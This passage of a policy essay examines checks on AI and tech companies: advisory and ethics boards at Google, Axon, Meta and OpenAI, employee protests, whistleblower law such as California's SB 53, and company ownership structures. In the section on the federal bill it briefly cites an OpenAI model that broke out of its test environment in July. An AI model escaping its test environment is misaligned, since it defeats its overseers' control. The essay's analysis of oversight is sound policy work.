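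An AI company could copy the legal structure, but obeying a binding decision about a launch would cost it far more. Restoring one deleted post costs Meta almost nothing, while delaying a major product for three months might cost an AI company a quarter's revenue. Meta's agreement to obey outsiders on inexpensive decisions is therefore little evidence that another company would obey them on expensive ones.

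### Google's council and Axon's board

Google's outside council failed before it could give any advice. Kent Walker, a senior Google executive, announced the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council on 26 March 2019 in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (Walker, 2019). Its eight members were to meet four times that year to discuss hard questions under the company's AI Principles. Within a week one had declined to serve, according to Bloomberg's *Google Scraps New AI Ethics Council After Outcry*. Google employees were also campaigning against another member, Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Their open letter, quoted in *Google Workers Want Heritage Foundation President with ‘Anti-LGBTQ’ Views Off A.I. Council* (Kowitt, 2019), called her "vocally anti-trans, anti-LGBTQ, and anti-immigrant". Google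 closed the council on 4 April, nine days after announcing it.

One member thought that something useful was lost when the council ended. Bryson (2019), in *What We Lost When We Lost Google ATEAC*, wrote that the council was to spend its whole first meeting testing a face recognition policy that Google had drafted internally. That would have taken at least a quarter of the time Google expected from its members.

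Schuett and colleagues treat the episode as a lesson in choosing the first members. A more careful search might have helped, but Google had said it wanted diverse perspectives, and a council with both progressive academics and prominent conservatives was likely to offend some people. The council's legal structure was at least as weak as its member selection. Google created the council in a blog post and ended it by adding a note at the top of the same post. It didn't need approval from any trustees, and it had announced no term for the council beyond the end of the year.

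Axon's board lasted longer and had more influence. After the board's first report in 2019, Axon agreed not to develop face-matching products, given the state of the technology at the time, according to the Policing Project's *Axon AI Ethics Board*. In their statement, the former members also credit the board with persuading the company to withdraw a tool that collected data from social media. Neither decision required binding powers, because the members had useful expertise and the company listened to them for a time.

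The board's relationship with Axon broke down over taser-equipped drones, which the company proposed in 2021. *Axon's Project ION* (Friedman, Abd-Almageed and colleagues, 2023), written by nine former board members with the Policing Project at New York University, describes more than a year of deliberation. The board narrowed the question to a pilot in which police would use a drone where they might otherwise fire a gun. It then worked out the safeguards it would want, including a lock to stop the officer from firing the taser until a supervisor had confirmed that the rules allowed it.

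In May 2022 the members voted eight to four against even this limited pilot. The four in favour thought the drones might prevent enough of the thousand or more fatal police shootings in America each year to justify a trial in a few cities. The other eight took that benefit seriously but doubted that police forces would follow the safeguards, partly because forces vary widely in quality and officers often escape liability for abuses.

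Less than three weeks later, after the school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced that it would develop taser drones to stop mass shootings, including in schools. The board had never evaluated that use. Axon had promised to consult the members before making such announcements, but it told them shortly before going public, and they objected strongly. On 6 June nine members resigned.

Nine of the twelve members of the Axon AI Ethics Board resigned. Twelve is the right figure for June 2022. Friedman and colleagues give it, and it matches the vote of eight to four. Schuett and colleagues give eleven, which was the board's size in 2019, according to the board's own report. Police Magazine's *Axon Pauses Development of Active Shooter Response Drone* (2022) gives thirteen.

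Axon paused the project the same day. Its chief executive, Rick Smith, said he had meant to start a conversation and now better appreciated the issues, according to MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022). The board disbanded soon after. In September 2022 the company set up an Ethics and Equity Advisory Council, which advises on a limited number of products each year. Axon calls it independent, but The Markup's *Axon’s Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023) found that an Axon executive vice president led it. The old board's reports also seemed to have disappeared from the company's website.

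Axon remained interested in the idea. In April 2023 it said it saw longer-term opportunities to put "less-lethal" weapons on robots, and in July it bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian drone maker. By September it still had no taser drone on sale.

Axon also returned to face recognition. In December 2025, the Associated Press reported, police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras that looked for about 7,000 people on watch lists. Smith described the trial as early research and said the technology had become much more accurate since 2019. He may be right, and Axon's original promise depended on the state of the technology. But the board that had judged face recognition too unreliable was no longer there to check whether it had improved enough. The board's former chair, Barry Friedman, said Axon should publish its evaluations.

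### OpenAI's council on well-being

OpenAI announced its Expert Council on Well-Being and AI, made up of researchers on mental health and technology, on 14 October 2025. OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) describes the members' role as advising the company, posing questions and helping to define healthy interactions with AI. OpenAI had already said in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that it "remains accountable for the choices we make". This fairly describes the limits of an advisory board, but it also leaves the company free to ignore the council's advice.

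Hours after OpenAI introduced the council, its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would offer erotica to adults. Council members discussed the plan with the company in January 2026 and unanimously opposed it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarises reporting by The Wall Street Journal. They feared that users would become emotionally dependent and that minors would get round the age checks. One member, recalling users who had killed themselves after forming intense bonds with ChatGPT, said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". The company had already told the council it intended to go ahead.

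OpenAI had its own evidence that the worry about minors was justified. Its age detection system had at times classified about 12 per cent of minors as adults. ChatGPT had roughly 100 million under-age users a week, so that error rate could have meant treating millions of them as adults.

In early March OpenAI postponed the launch but still planned to release the feature. It said that other products came first and that internal concerns and technical problems had also contributed to the delay. Later that month the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had put development on hold indefinitely. The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* adds that the company wanted to wait for long-term research.

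The council got the outcome it had asked for, but probably not through its own efforts. OpenAI kept to its plan after the council unanimously advised against it in January. Citing the Financial Times, heise online's *OpenAI also buries plans for ChatGPT adult mode* reports that investor criticism and internal resistance were decisive. The council's opposition may have strengthened those critics' arguments, especially after the Journal made it public. The same advice might well have changed nothing if investors had been enthusiastic and the age checks had worked.

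### Resignation as a sanction

Defenders of advisory boards respond to this record by arguing that a company that recruits respected people benefits from their reputations and loses that benefit if they resign. When most of Axon's board resigned, the company paused the project the same day, faster than any court would have acted. On this view, even a board without a vote can damage the company's reputation by resigning, and the company knows this in advance.

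Threatening to resign is more useful than resigning, because members who leave lose their access to the company's plans. The threat didn't deter Axon. Friedman told The Markup that he had begged Smith not to announce the drones without consulting the board. Smith either didn't expect most of the members to leave or thought the announcement was worth losing them.

The resignations were effective for several reasons. Nine members left together and gave one clear explanation, so they were hard to dismiss as a faction. The drones were still a concept, so Axon could pause the project without losing much. Axon also sells mainly to police forces and other public agencies, and the politicians who oversee them may not want to defend a supplier that has just lost its ethics board. Resignations would put less pressure on a company with millions of individual customers, few of whom have heard of its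 advisers.

The members also needed to be free to explain their resignations. They had signed non-disclosure agreements that covered future products, but Friedman and colleagues could publish their account because Axon had already made its plans public. If Axon had quietly continued with the drones, the members could still have resigned, but they could have told the public very little about why. Advisers who want to be able to use public resignation as a sanction should negotiate the right to explain it before they join.

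Someone else then has to make use of the delay that a resignation causes. At Axon, an American foundation submitted a shareholder proposal to end the drone programme, citing the company's failure to seek meaningful input from its own advisers. But the advisers most willing to object had left, and Axon was free to appoint a more compliant council. Resignation works best when the company can still drop a project easily, and is a poor defence if the company is prepared to revive the project a few years later.

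### The companion chatbot before two boards

Suppose the chatbot company has an advisory board like Axon's, which meets twice a year. The next meeting is three months away and the launch is in six weeks, so someone must call a special meeting. If only the company can do that, the head of the product has an incentive to delay it. The tester may not know that she is allowed to write to the members.

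Say the board does meet in the third week. The psychiatrist on it recognises the danger in the test results, and the members unanimously advise delaying the launch. The chief executive thanks them and keeps the date. The members tell him privately that they will resign on launch day.

This threat has some force, because a companion bot needs the trust of parents and investors, and losing its mental health advisers would be a terrible start. But the members have signed non-disclosure agreements, so they can announce that they have left but can't describe the conversations that alarmed them. The chief executive's decision depends on how much bad press he expects. He may launch on schedule if he thinks the story will last only a week, but if he delays, the board will have succeeded without any formal power.

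Suppose the company now has an external board backed by a trust, as Meta's is. A contract requires the company to send the board its test results and get its consent before releasing any product that might cause psychological injury. The board members ask for the full conversations as well as the summary. In the fourth week, they refuse consent until a repeat test meets a stated standard. The head of the product can still appeal to the chief executive, but the chief executive can't lawfully approve the release alone.

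He has other ways to resist the board. He can launch, break the contract and pay whatever a court awards. He can argue that the companion is an update to an existing chatbot, which the agreement doesn't cover. Or he can accept the delay and give the board less money when its funding runs out. A carefully drafted contract would help with some of this. It could define products by their risks, whatever the company calls them, and require funding several years ahead. It could also let the tester contact the board directly, so that the company doesn't control everything the members hear.

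The product team also has a serious objection to the binding board. The board's members don't profit from a launch, but they don't suffer from a delay either. Newspapers will blame them if they approve the bot and a teenager dies, but nobody will blame them if a delay leaves lonely people without it for three more months. That gives them a reason to refuse too often. Schuett and colleagues accept that a board with substantial powers would itself need oversight.

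One answer is to make the ethics board publish its reasons and to let the company's directors overrule it by an equally large majority, an option that Schuett and colleagues raise. That would return the final decision to people who answer to shareholders. But the directors, rather than the chief executive alone, would have to vote for the launch after the ethics board had publicly explained its refusal.

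## The case for giving employees the power to object

Every board described so far depends on someone inside the company to tell it what is wrong. The tester found the chatbot's fault before any director or outside psychiatrist could have heard of it, and the engineers who trained the bot can probably guess at faults nobody has tested for. Supporters of employee power want these people to have a say in decisions as well as supply the facts.

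Supporters also argue that staff have leverage because they are hard to replace. A company can replace an ethics adviser in a month, but few people know how to train a frontier model. *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (Reis, 2025) draws on work by Haydn Belfield, who attributed earlier successes of activist AI staff to a shared culture and the bargaining power that comes with scarce talent. On this view, staff are a stronger check than any board, because the company needs their cooperation every working day and may have no product if engineers withhold their work, whereas a board that withholds consent leaves it with a legal problem.

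Employees score badly on the ladders for ambition and independence. They have no formal authority over a launch. The company hires them, pays them and can dismiss them, and many own its shares, so a delay costs them money too. Their strength is enforceability, since they don't need a court's permission to stop working. But many employees have to act together for this to work, and they can do it for any purpose. In November 2023, most of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave unless the directors reinstated the chief executive they had just dismissed. The power is also uneven, because a well-known researcher can find another job within days, while a contractor who labels training data usually can't. Employees also lose leverage as AI becomes able to do more of their work, because the company loses less when they leave.

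### Ways to object

An internal reporting channel is the easiest way for an employee to object. She can send a concern, sometimes anonymously, to someone who can fix the problem before it causes embarrassment. But the company chooses who reads the reports. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis of California's law, warns that employees may avoid a channel run by the company's lawyers, who owe their duty to the company, or by an executive who could be the subject of a report.

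A right to refuse work would let employees decline a project and keep their jobs, but few have one. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) describes what Sofia Liguori did without it. She joined Google DeepMind in 2023 and worked on AI for electricity grids. The day after Google announced a classified military contract in April 2026, she stopped working by combining sick leave with holiday, and she resigned in October. Even a formal right to refuse might not have satisfied her. The same general-purpose model can serve a power grid and an army, so an engineer who declines every military project may still improve the model that the military uses.

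Managers can learn from an open letter how many people object and get some idea of how many might leave. Such letters are easy to sign, but managers can easily ignore them. Resignations are harder to ignore, but people who leave can no longer see what the company does next, as Axon's former advisers discovered.

A union can negotiate a conscientious objection clause into a collective agreement. A company can cancel its own policy on conscientious objection whenever it likes, but it would have to renegotiate the agreement to remove the clause, and the union can support a member who invokes it.

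Finally, an employee can report the danger to a public authority with legal power over the company, under a law that forbids her employer from punishing her. This works only if the law covers both her and the kind of danger she has found, and in AI it often doesn't.

### Project Maven

The best-known success came in 2018, after Google had agreed to help the Pentagon with Project Maven, which used AI to identify people and vehicles in drone footage. About 4,000 employees signed a letter asking Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, to cancel the contract and promise that Google would never build technology for war. Around a dozen resigned. In June, Google told staff that it would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019, and within a week it published its AI Principles, which ruled out building AI for weapons.

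Staff ended Google's part in one project and won a written rule, but the project continued with other Pentagon suppliers, including Palantir. Google dropped the rule in February 2025 and fourteen months later agreed to supply AI for classified military work.

In *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026) found similar histories elsewhere. They studied 43 cases in which people made demands of those responsible for an AI system, through lawsuits, protests, complaints and staff campaigns, and concluded that success was often "partial, reversible, or limited in scope". They chose well-documented and prominent cases, so their sample can't show how often such campaigns succeed. They recommend treating the period after a concession as a separate stage that needs its own pressure. That advice fits Maven, where Google's staff won a rule but no say over changing it.

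Giving up Maven also cost Google little. The company reportedly told staff the contract was worth $9 million, when its parent's annual revenue exceeded $100 billion. But internal emails reported at the time suggested the work could grow to $250 million a year.

Some people would not call the outcome a success, because nobody elected Google's engineers, while the Pentagon answers to an elected government. The staff's defenders can reply that refusing to build something is different from forbidding it, and that the Pentagon remained free to hire Palantir. This is a good answer as long as other suppliers exist, but it also limits what the staff can claim to have prevented.

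### Project Nimbus and Microsoft's contracts with Israel

Google and Amazon have supplied cloud computing and AI to the Israeli government since 2021 under Project Nimbus, a contract reportedly worth $1.2 billion. In October 2021, employees of both companies published an anonymous letter asking them to withdraw, but neither did. In April 2024, Google dismissed about 50 people after sit-ins at its offices, saying they had disrupted work.

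The managers may not have been free to give in. In October 2025 the Guardian reported that the contract forbids Google and Amazon from suspending or withdrawing Israel's access to their services, even if Israel breaks their terms of use. Israeli officials had reportedly foreseen that employees and shareholders might press the companies to pull out. If the report is right, the companies could not do what staff were asking without breaching the contract. Under such a contract, a campaign that starts after the signing is too late, and most employees learn of a deal only when the company announces it.

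Microsoft had kept more freedom to restrict how customers used its services. Some employees had campaigned against its work for the Israeli military since 2024, and interrupted company events in 2025. In August that year, the Guardian and two partner publications reported that an Israeli intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft's standard terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians, and in September, after a review, the company cut the unit off from some cloud storage and AI services. It kept its other work for the Israeli military, and it dismissed several protesters, including two who had occupied the office of its president, Brad Smith.

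The campaign probably helped by making the subject hard for Microsoft's leaders to avoid. But staff had been protesting for more than a year before the company acted, which it did within weeks of a report that identified a specific customer and breach. Smith publicly thanked the Guardian for its reporting. The protesters gained most from evidence that the customer had broken an existing rule and from a contract that let Microsoft enforce it.

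### Google DeepMind and the Pentagon

Google's agreement with the Pentagon in April 2026 set off another employee campaign, but unlike the one against Maven, it did not get Google to give up the contract. Turner's *Why I Left Google DeepMind* describes a researcher's opposition to the deal from inside the company. He lobbied Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, and proposed a framework for such contracts, which he says nobody evaluated. Senior managers assured staff that Google would not give way to the government, and then the company signed. This is only his account, but he seems to have tried most of the channels open to a respected employee.

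On 1 May the Pentagon named Google among eight companies with agreements covering AI on its classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). With eight suppliers, the Pentagon could probably have managed without any one of them. A Google director left in June over the military contracts, and the director's criticism gave Collins's *Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass* (2026) its title. Liguori and others followed in the autumn. By late October none of these departures had led Google to end the agreement. They came one at a time over several months, whereas nine members of Axon's board had left on a single day.

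Google DeepMind staff in London have turned to unions. On 12 November, the Communication Workers Union and Unite asked the Central Arbitration Committee, a British government body, to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot on recognition. The law would require the company to respect the result. A union official quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026) said that managers had treated earlier talks as an "administrative box-ticking exercise". Google DeepMind said it had acted in good faith and listened to employees on both sides.

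The vote had still not taken place on 1 December, when Steinhorn (2026) wrote in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* that the union would represent 1,200 staff. WIRED had put the number at about 1,000. The organisers want a collective agreement that lets members refuse work on ethical grounds, such as work on technology that could help governments kill civilians indiscriminately or spy on people.

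Even if they win the vote, they may not get that clause. When the arbitration committee imposes recognition, British law requires the employer to bargain over pay, hours and holidays, but over other subjects only if both sides agree. Google could therefore recognise the union and decline to discuss conscientious objection. Members would then have to rely on their bargaining power, though they would at least be organised. Recruiting has also become easier. A new law gives British unions a right to enter workplaces, and *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (Stan, 2026) reports that Google will admit another union, Prospect, to its offices.

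### How contracts silence staff

AI companies' contracts often restrict employees' freedom to object publicly. A confidentiality agreement forbids an employee to reveal what she learned at work, and a non-disparagement agreement forbids her to criticise the company, even using public facts.

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign lifelong non-disparagement agreements. Those who refused risked losing their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts how Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign with nearly $2 million at stake. After journalists revealed the terms, OpenAI dropped them, released former employees from their agreements and said it had never taken back anyone's vested equity. But such a threat can silence employees without being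 carried out, because they may sign to protect their savings.

In June 2024, Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They wrote that broad confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns", and that ordinary whistleblower laws were little help because many of the risks they feared weren't yet illegal. They asked companies to stop using non-disparagement terms to suppress criticism about risks, to tolerate open criticism, and to set up an anonymous way to reach directors, regulators and an independent expert body. They also asked companies not to punish employees who went public after these other routes had failed. This last request is the most contentious, because each employee would decide for herself whether the other routes had failed, and she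 might reveal trade secrets or help an attacker.

The complaint persisted in November 2026. Wilkins (2026), in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*, reported growing frustration at DeepMind in London over legally binding limits on what employees may say about AI. The limits may still apply after employees leave, according to Spider's Web's *Google rozwija potężną AI. Pracownicy żądają prawa do ostrzegania* (2026), a Polish report on the same dispute.

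Fear of dismissal can silence employees even if no contract forbids them to speak. In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to ChatGPT's planned adult mode and raising concerns about child safety. The company's council on well-being opposed the same product that month. Sayidali and colleagues report that OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and that the reason was sexual discrimination against a male employee. She denies the allegation.

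The public facts don't settle who is right. The timing fits retaliation, but a company must be able to dismiss a manager for misconduct even if she has recently opposed a product. Her former colleagues may not know either, so even if OpenAI has told the whole truth, the dismissal will lead some of them to conclude that objecting is too risky.

### Whistleblower law in California

Laws against retaliation are meant to deal with uncertainty about why an employee was dismissed. In California, an employee who sues must first show that her report contributed to her dismissal. The employer then has to prove that it would have dismissed her anyway. But this rule helps her only if the law protected her report.

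California's general whistleblower law protects employees in every industry who report what they reasonably believe is illegal. SB 53, in force since January 2026, extends this for frontier AI. It requires the biggest developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and tell the truth about catastrophic risks and how they manage them. Any employee can therefore report to the authorities that her company has broken its own framework or misled the public about it. The company must also publish a justification for any significant change to the framework, and she can report a failure to do so. Before SB 53, a company that broke its own safety rule usually risked only its reputation.

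Staff who want to warn about a danger that breaks no law have much less protection. SB 53 covers them only if they are responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". That might mean anyone who works on information security, or only a few members of a safety team, and a court may have to decide. The danger must also be catastrophic, meaning that a single incident threatens to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must contribute to the incident by giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping control.

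An employee can take such a warning to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, their manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. The biggest developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, give monthly updates to anyone who uses it and brief their directors every quarter. Employees who warn the public have no explicit protection, even if the danger is urgent.

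The bill's sponsor, Scott Wiener, accepted amendments in the final weeks that restricted who qualified for protection and what they could report, according to Winshell (2025) in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, published by the San Francisco Public Press. An earlier draft had covered contractors as well as employees, as an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee confirms. Leaving out contractors is a serious omission because AI companies often hire outsiders to attack their models and test them for dangers. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor had requested, noted that wider coverage could make companies more accountable but would also cost them more, since they would need extra reporting channels.

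The Institute for Law & AI also criticises the thresholds. A model that threatened hundreds of people separately, at different times, might not meet the definition, while New York's law protects someone who reports a serious danger to even one person. California's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, and the companies with the heaviest duties under SB 53 have annual revenue above $500 million. In January 2026 only OpenAI was publicly known to be in that group. The employee can also sue, and a large award would deter a company more than the fine, but critics disagree about what she could win. The institute expects her to be entitled to damages, whereas Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* criticises the law for lacking compensatory and punitive damages and predicts long, expensive litigation over it.

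### Europe and the federal bill

The European Union's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects more people. It covers contractors, job applicants and former staff as well as employees, and it forbids retaliation against relatives who work in the same field. Companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal reporting channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and respond within three months. A whistleblower may go public if the authorities fail to act, or if she reasonably believes the public is in imminent danger.

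Since August 2026 the directive has applied to breaches of the EU's AI Act, which also gives people a right to complain to a market surveillance authority. The directive still covers only reports of breaches of EU law or conduct that defeats the law's purpose. That can include ignoring a serious risk before anyone gets hurt, because the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce such risks.

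Most frontier researchers work in America or Britain, where the directive doesn't apply. British law already protects workers who report, in the public interest, a reasonable belief that someone's health or safety is in danger, and it cancels contract terms that would prevent such a report. DeepMind's staff may therefore be freer to report such dangers than their contracts suggest, although they would have to meet stricter conditions before going to a newspaper.

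America has no federal whistleblower law written for AI. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody has broken a law. It would also stop companies from using employment contracts to force disputes into private arbitration. A worker who suffered retaliation could get her job back and receive back pay and compensation, according to a Grassley press release published by Capitol Releases.

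The bill went to a Senate committee and stayed there. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass. In August, Sayidali and colleagues still described the amendment as the proposal's best chance of reaching a vote. They illustrate the gap in legal protection with the OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment in July. If an employee had foreseen the escape and warned the government, it is unclear whether any law would have protected her.

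### Thirty whistleblowers

Legal protection is useful only if people come forward. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) studied what had motivated whistleblowers in other industries. They drew 30 cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American charity. The cases ran from 1978 to 2020 and covered 15 industries. For each, Beri spent 90 minutes to three hours reading interviews, news reports and academic work, and recorded 58 facts about the person, the wrongdoing and what followed. Where the sources were unclear, the paper gives results as a range.

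At least 90 per cent of the whistleblowers worked for the organisation they exposed, and about four-fifths of these insiders were mid-level employees or executives. Half reported first to someone inside the organisation, but at least 83 per cent eventually went to an outsider. This supports the view that staff see problems early and suggests that internal channels often failed them, although people whose employers quickly fixed the problem are unlikely to appear on a list of famous whistleblowers.

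Between 57 and 67 per cent of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation. Employers unjustly dismissed 20 to 30 per cent, and at least four people received death threats. Whistleblowing damaged the careers of about half, though it helped the careers of some. At least 87 per cent seemed to have acted partly for moral reasons. Many had to overcome fear of retaliation, pressure from the people around them or doubt that anyone would act on what they said.

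Beri and Baker acknowledge that the sample is biased. It contains only famous people whose reports succeeded, so it can't show how many warnings fail or how many employees stay silent. Only four of the 30 tried to stay anonymous, but people who stay anonymous are less likely to become famous. None of the cases comes from a frontier AI company. The findings are more reliable for describing what a determined whistleblower may go through than for estimating how likely each outcome is.

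Beri and Baker recommend a dedicated AI whistleblower office that accepts anonymous tips, advises people who aren't sure whether they have seen a violation, and has enough staff to read the tips it receives. The US Securities and Exchange Commission received about 25,000 tips in 2024 and rewarded 47 people. Beri and Baker also want the office to pay whistleblowers a share of any penalty, as the commission does, at 10 to 30 per cent or more.

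Rewards would be hard to apply to AI under current law. If the reward is a share of the penalty, an employee who reports a legal danger gets nothing. SB 53 offers no reward, and its largest fine is $1 million per violation. Thirty per cent of that would be $300,000, a small fraction of what Kokotajlo stood to lose.

### The companion chatbot from the tester's desk

The tester has six weeks before launch, a folder of test results and company shares that haven't fully vested. She first reports her concerns through the internal channel. If SB 53's strictest rules apply to her employer, it must update her within a month, which leaves about two weeks before launch. The directors may not hear of her report until their next quarterly briefing, when the bot could already be on sale.

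She considers writing to the attorney general. SB 53 probably won't protect a warning about the danger itself, because the bot harms people one at a time and not through a weapon, a cyberattack or an escape from control. Grassley's bill would protect her much better, because a bot that draws people further into self-harm is plausibly a substantial and specific danger to public health. For now, she needs a breach of the law to report. Since January 2026, California has required operators of companion chatbots to maintain a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. If she has reasonable cause to believe that her company isn't maintaining one, the state's general whistleblower law protects her report, though it may not if she works for an outside testing firm.

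The attorney general is unlikely to finish an investigation within six weeks, so the tester's best chance of stopping the launch is with the four engineers who keep the bot running. The head of product can find another tester by Monday, but she can't replace the engineers as easily. If they read the test results and refuse to put the bot into service, the chief executive has to deal with them before the launch date. The engineers have shares too, and each will want to know who else is refusing before saying anything.

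## The case for changing who controls the company

The four engineers own shares in the company that wants to sell the chatbot. So do the chief executive and most of the managers who would hear their objection, and investors elect the directors above them. Some people think this explains why the other arrangements fail when they matter most. Reviewers, outside advisers and protesting staff have to persuade people who gain from growth to accept less of it. Those people may well agree to a small loss, but they still have the final say over larger ones.

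The proposed remedy is to give the power to appoint directors to someone else, such as a charity or a group of trustees who own no shares. Directors appointed this way don't risk losing their seats by voting for a delay. They can dismiss the chief executive, so he has a reason to consider their views before making decisions. They can also take up any subject without having to foresee a dangerous product and write it into a contract, as an outside ethics board must.

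Companies in other industries have worked this way for decades. The Novo Nordisk Foundation in Denmark holds about three-quarters of the votes in the drug maker Novo Nordisk but owns little more than a quarter of its capital. In October 2025 seven of the company's directors, including the chair, announced that they would leave after a disagreement with the foundation, which complained that the board had reacted too slowly to changes in the American market for weight-loss drugs. The foundation clearly had power over the company, but its complaint was commercial. A charitable owner can want growth as much as any investor, so it matters what purpose the new controller serves and who can hold it to that purpose.

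### What a public benefit corporation's directors owe

The mildest change is to alter directors' duties but still let investors elect the board. Anthropic and the commercial arm of OpenAI are public benefit corporations under Delaware law. Their directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company's conduct materially affects, and a public benefit named in the company's charter. Anthropic's charter commits it to developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity.

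This duty mainly protects cautious directors. A shareholder who sues because a delay reduced profits will find it harder to argue that the directors should have considered only profits. The duty makes the most difference when someone wants to buy the company. An ordinary Delaware board that has decided to sell must usually seek the best price, whereas a public benefit corporation's board may also consider what the buyer would do with the technology.

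The duty does much less to restrain directors who want to launch. Under the statute, they meet it if they are informed, have no conflicting interest and make a decision that some person of ordinary, sound judgement could approve. Directors who read the chatbot's test results and approved the launch for the sake of lonely users would probably meet the duty.

Few people can sue over how directors balance profit against other interests. Delaware allows it only for shareholders who together own at least 2 per cent of the company. If the shares trade on a stock exchange, the threshold is 2 per cent or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less. Two per cent of OpenAI's commercial arm would have cost roughly $15 billion at its value in September 2026. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, so shareholders there now need only $2 million worth. A user harmed by the chatbot could sue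 for her injury under ordinary law, but not over the directors' failure to weigh her interests. Even a successful shareholder would seldom win damages from the directors personally, because the statute doesn't treat a failure to balance as bad faith or disloyalty unless the company's charter does. Shareholders who complain that the directors give too little weight to profit can use the same right to sue.

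A company can also give up its status as a public benefit corporation. CNBC reported in 2025 that Elon Musk's company xAI, which was incorporated in Nevada, had done so by May 2024 without announcing the change.

Anthropic thought that being a public benefit corporation was not enough. It argues in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that directors of such a corporation may consider the public's interests but remain accountable to the stockholders who elect them. It therefore gave a separate body the right to elect some of its directors.

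### DeepMind's bid for autonomy

DeepMind's founders tried to obtain something similar after selling their company. When Google bought the London laboratory in January 2014, for a reported £400 million or more, it agreed to set up an ethics board, and the terms reportedly ruled out military use of DeepMind's work. The Economist's magazine *1843* reported in 2019 that the two sides had also signed an agreement giving the ethics board control of any artificial general intelligence (AGI) that DeepMind built. AGI means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Google never published the board's membership, so outsiders could not tell whether the board could do this.

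The founders then spent years seeking a separate legal status. According to press reports in 2021, one option was a company limited by guarantee, a British form without shareholders that many charities use. Google's parent, Alphabet, would have kept funding the research and received a licence to use the results. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that Google had ended the talks. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, had told staff the month before that an ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review their work. In April 2023 Google merged the laboratory with Google Brain, its other main AI research group.

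DeepMind had little to bargain with. Alphabet owned it, and in 2019 DeepMind lost £477 million and Alphabet wrote off £1.1 billion of DeepMind's debts. If the founders had resigned, the research and the computers would have stayed with Google. Google also had an understandable objection to the plan, since it would have been paying for technology it no longer controlled.

DeepMind's founders had the most leverage before they sold the company to Google, and they used it to get a promise that nobody outside Google could enforce. Twelve years later, when Google agreed to supply AI for classified military work, DeepMind's staff could protest or leave, but they had no separate board to appeal to.

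### OpenAI's directors against its staff and investors

OpenAI's founders separated control from investment at the start. They set it up as a nonprofit in 2015, and the commercial subsidiary they added in 2019 remained under the nonprofit's board. By November 2023 Microsoft had reportedly committed $13 billion, but no investor could elect or remove a director. The directors chose their own successors, could dismiss the chief executive and could stop any product. This board was at the top of the ladder for ambition and had three points out of four for independence, losing one because it depended on the company's managers for information.

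On 17 November four of the six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them but giving almost no details. One of the four, OpenAI's chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, testified in 2026 that he had been considering his concerns about Altman's leadership for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Altman had only a few minutes' warning, and Microsoft had little more.

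Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, resigned the same day. Investors pressed for Altman's return, and the directors appointed two interim chief executives in three days. Microsoft offered Altman and Brockman a new research group. On 20 November, 745 of roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to join them there unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. Sutskever also signed and apologised for his part in the dismissal. Many employees also had money at stake, because the crisis endangered a planned sale of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. By 22 November Altman was chief executive again, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him were leaving the board.

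The directors had the formal power to make their decision, but they gave way because they would otherwise have controlled a company with almost no staff. No court or regulator had overturned the decision, and no shareholder could.

*As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the law firm that reviewed the episode concluded in March 2024 that a breakdown in trust, rather than concerns about AI safety, had prompted Altman's dismissal. The firm also concluded that his conduct had not required his removal. These findings conflict with the view that the episode was a fight in which profit defeated safety.

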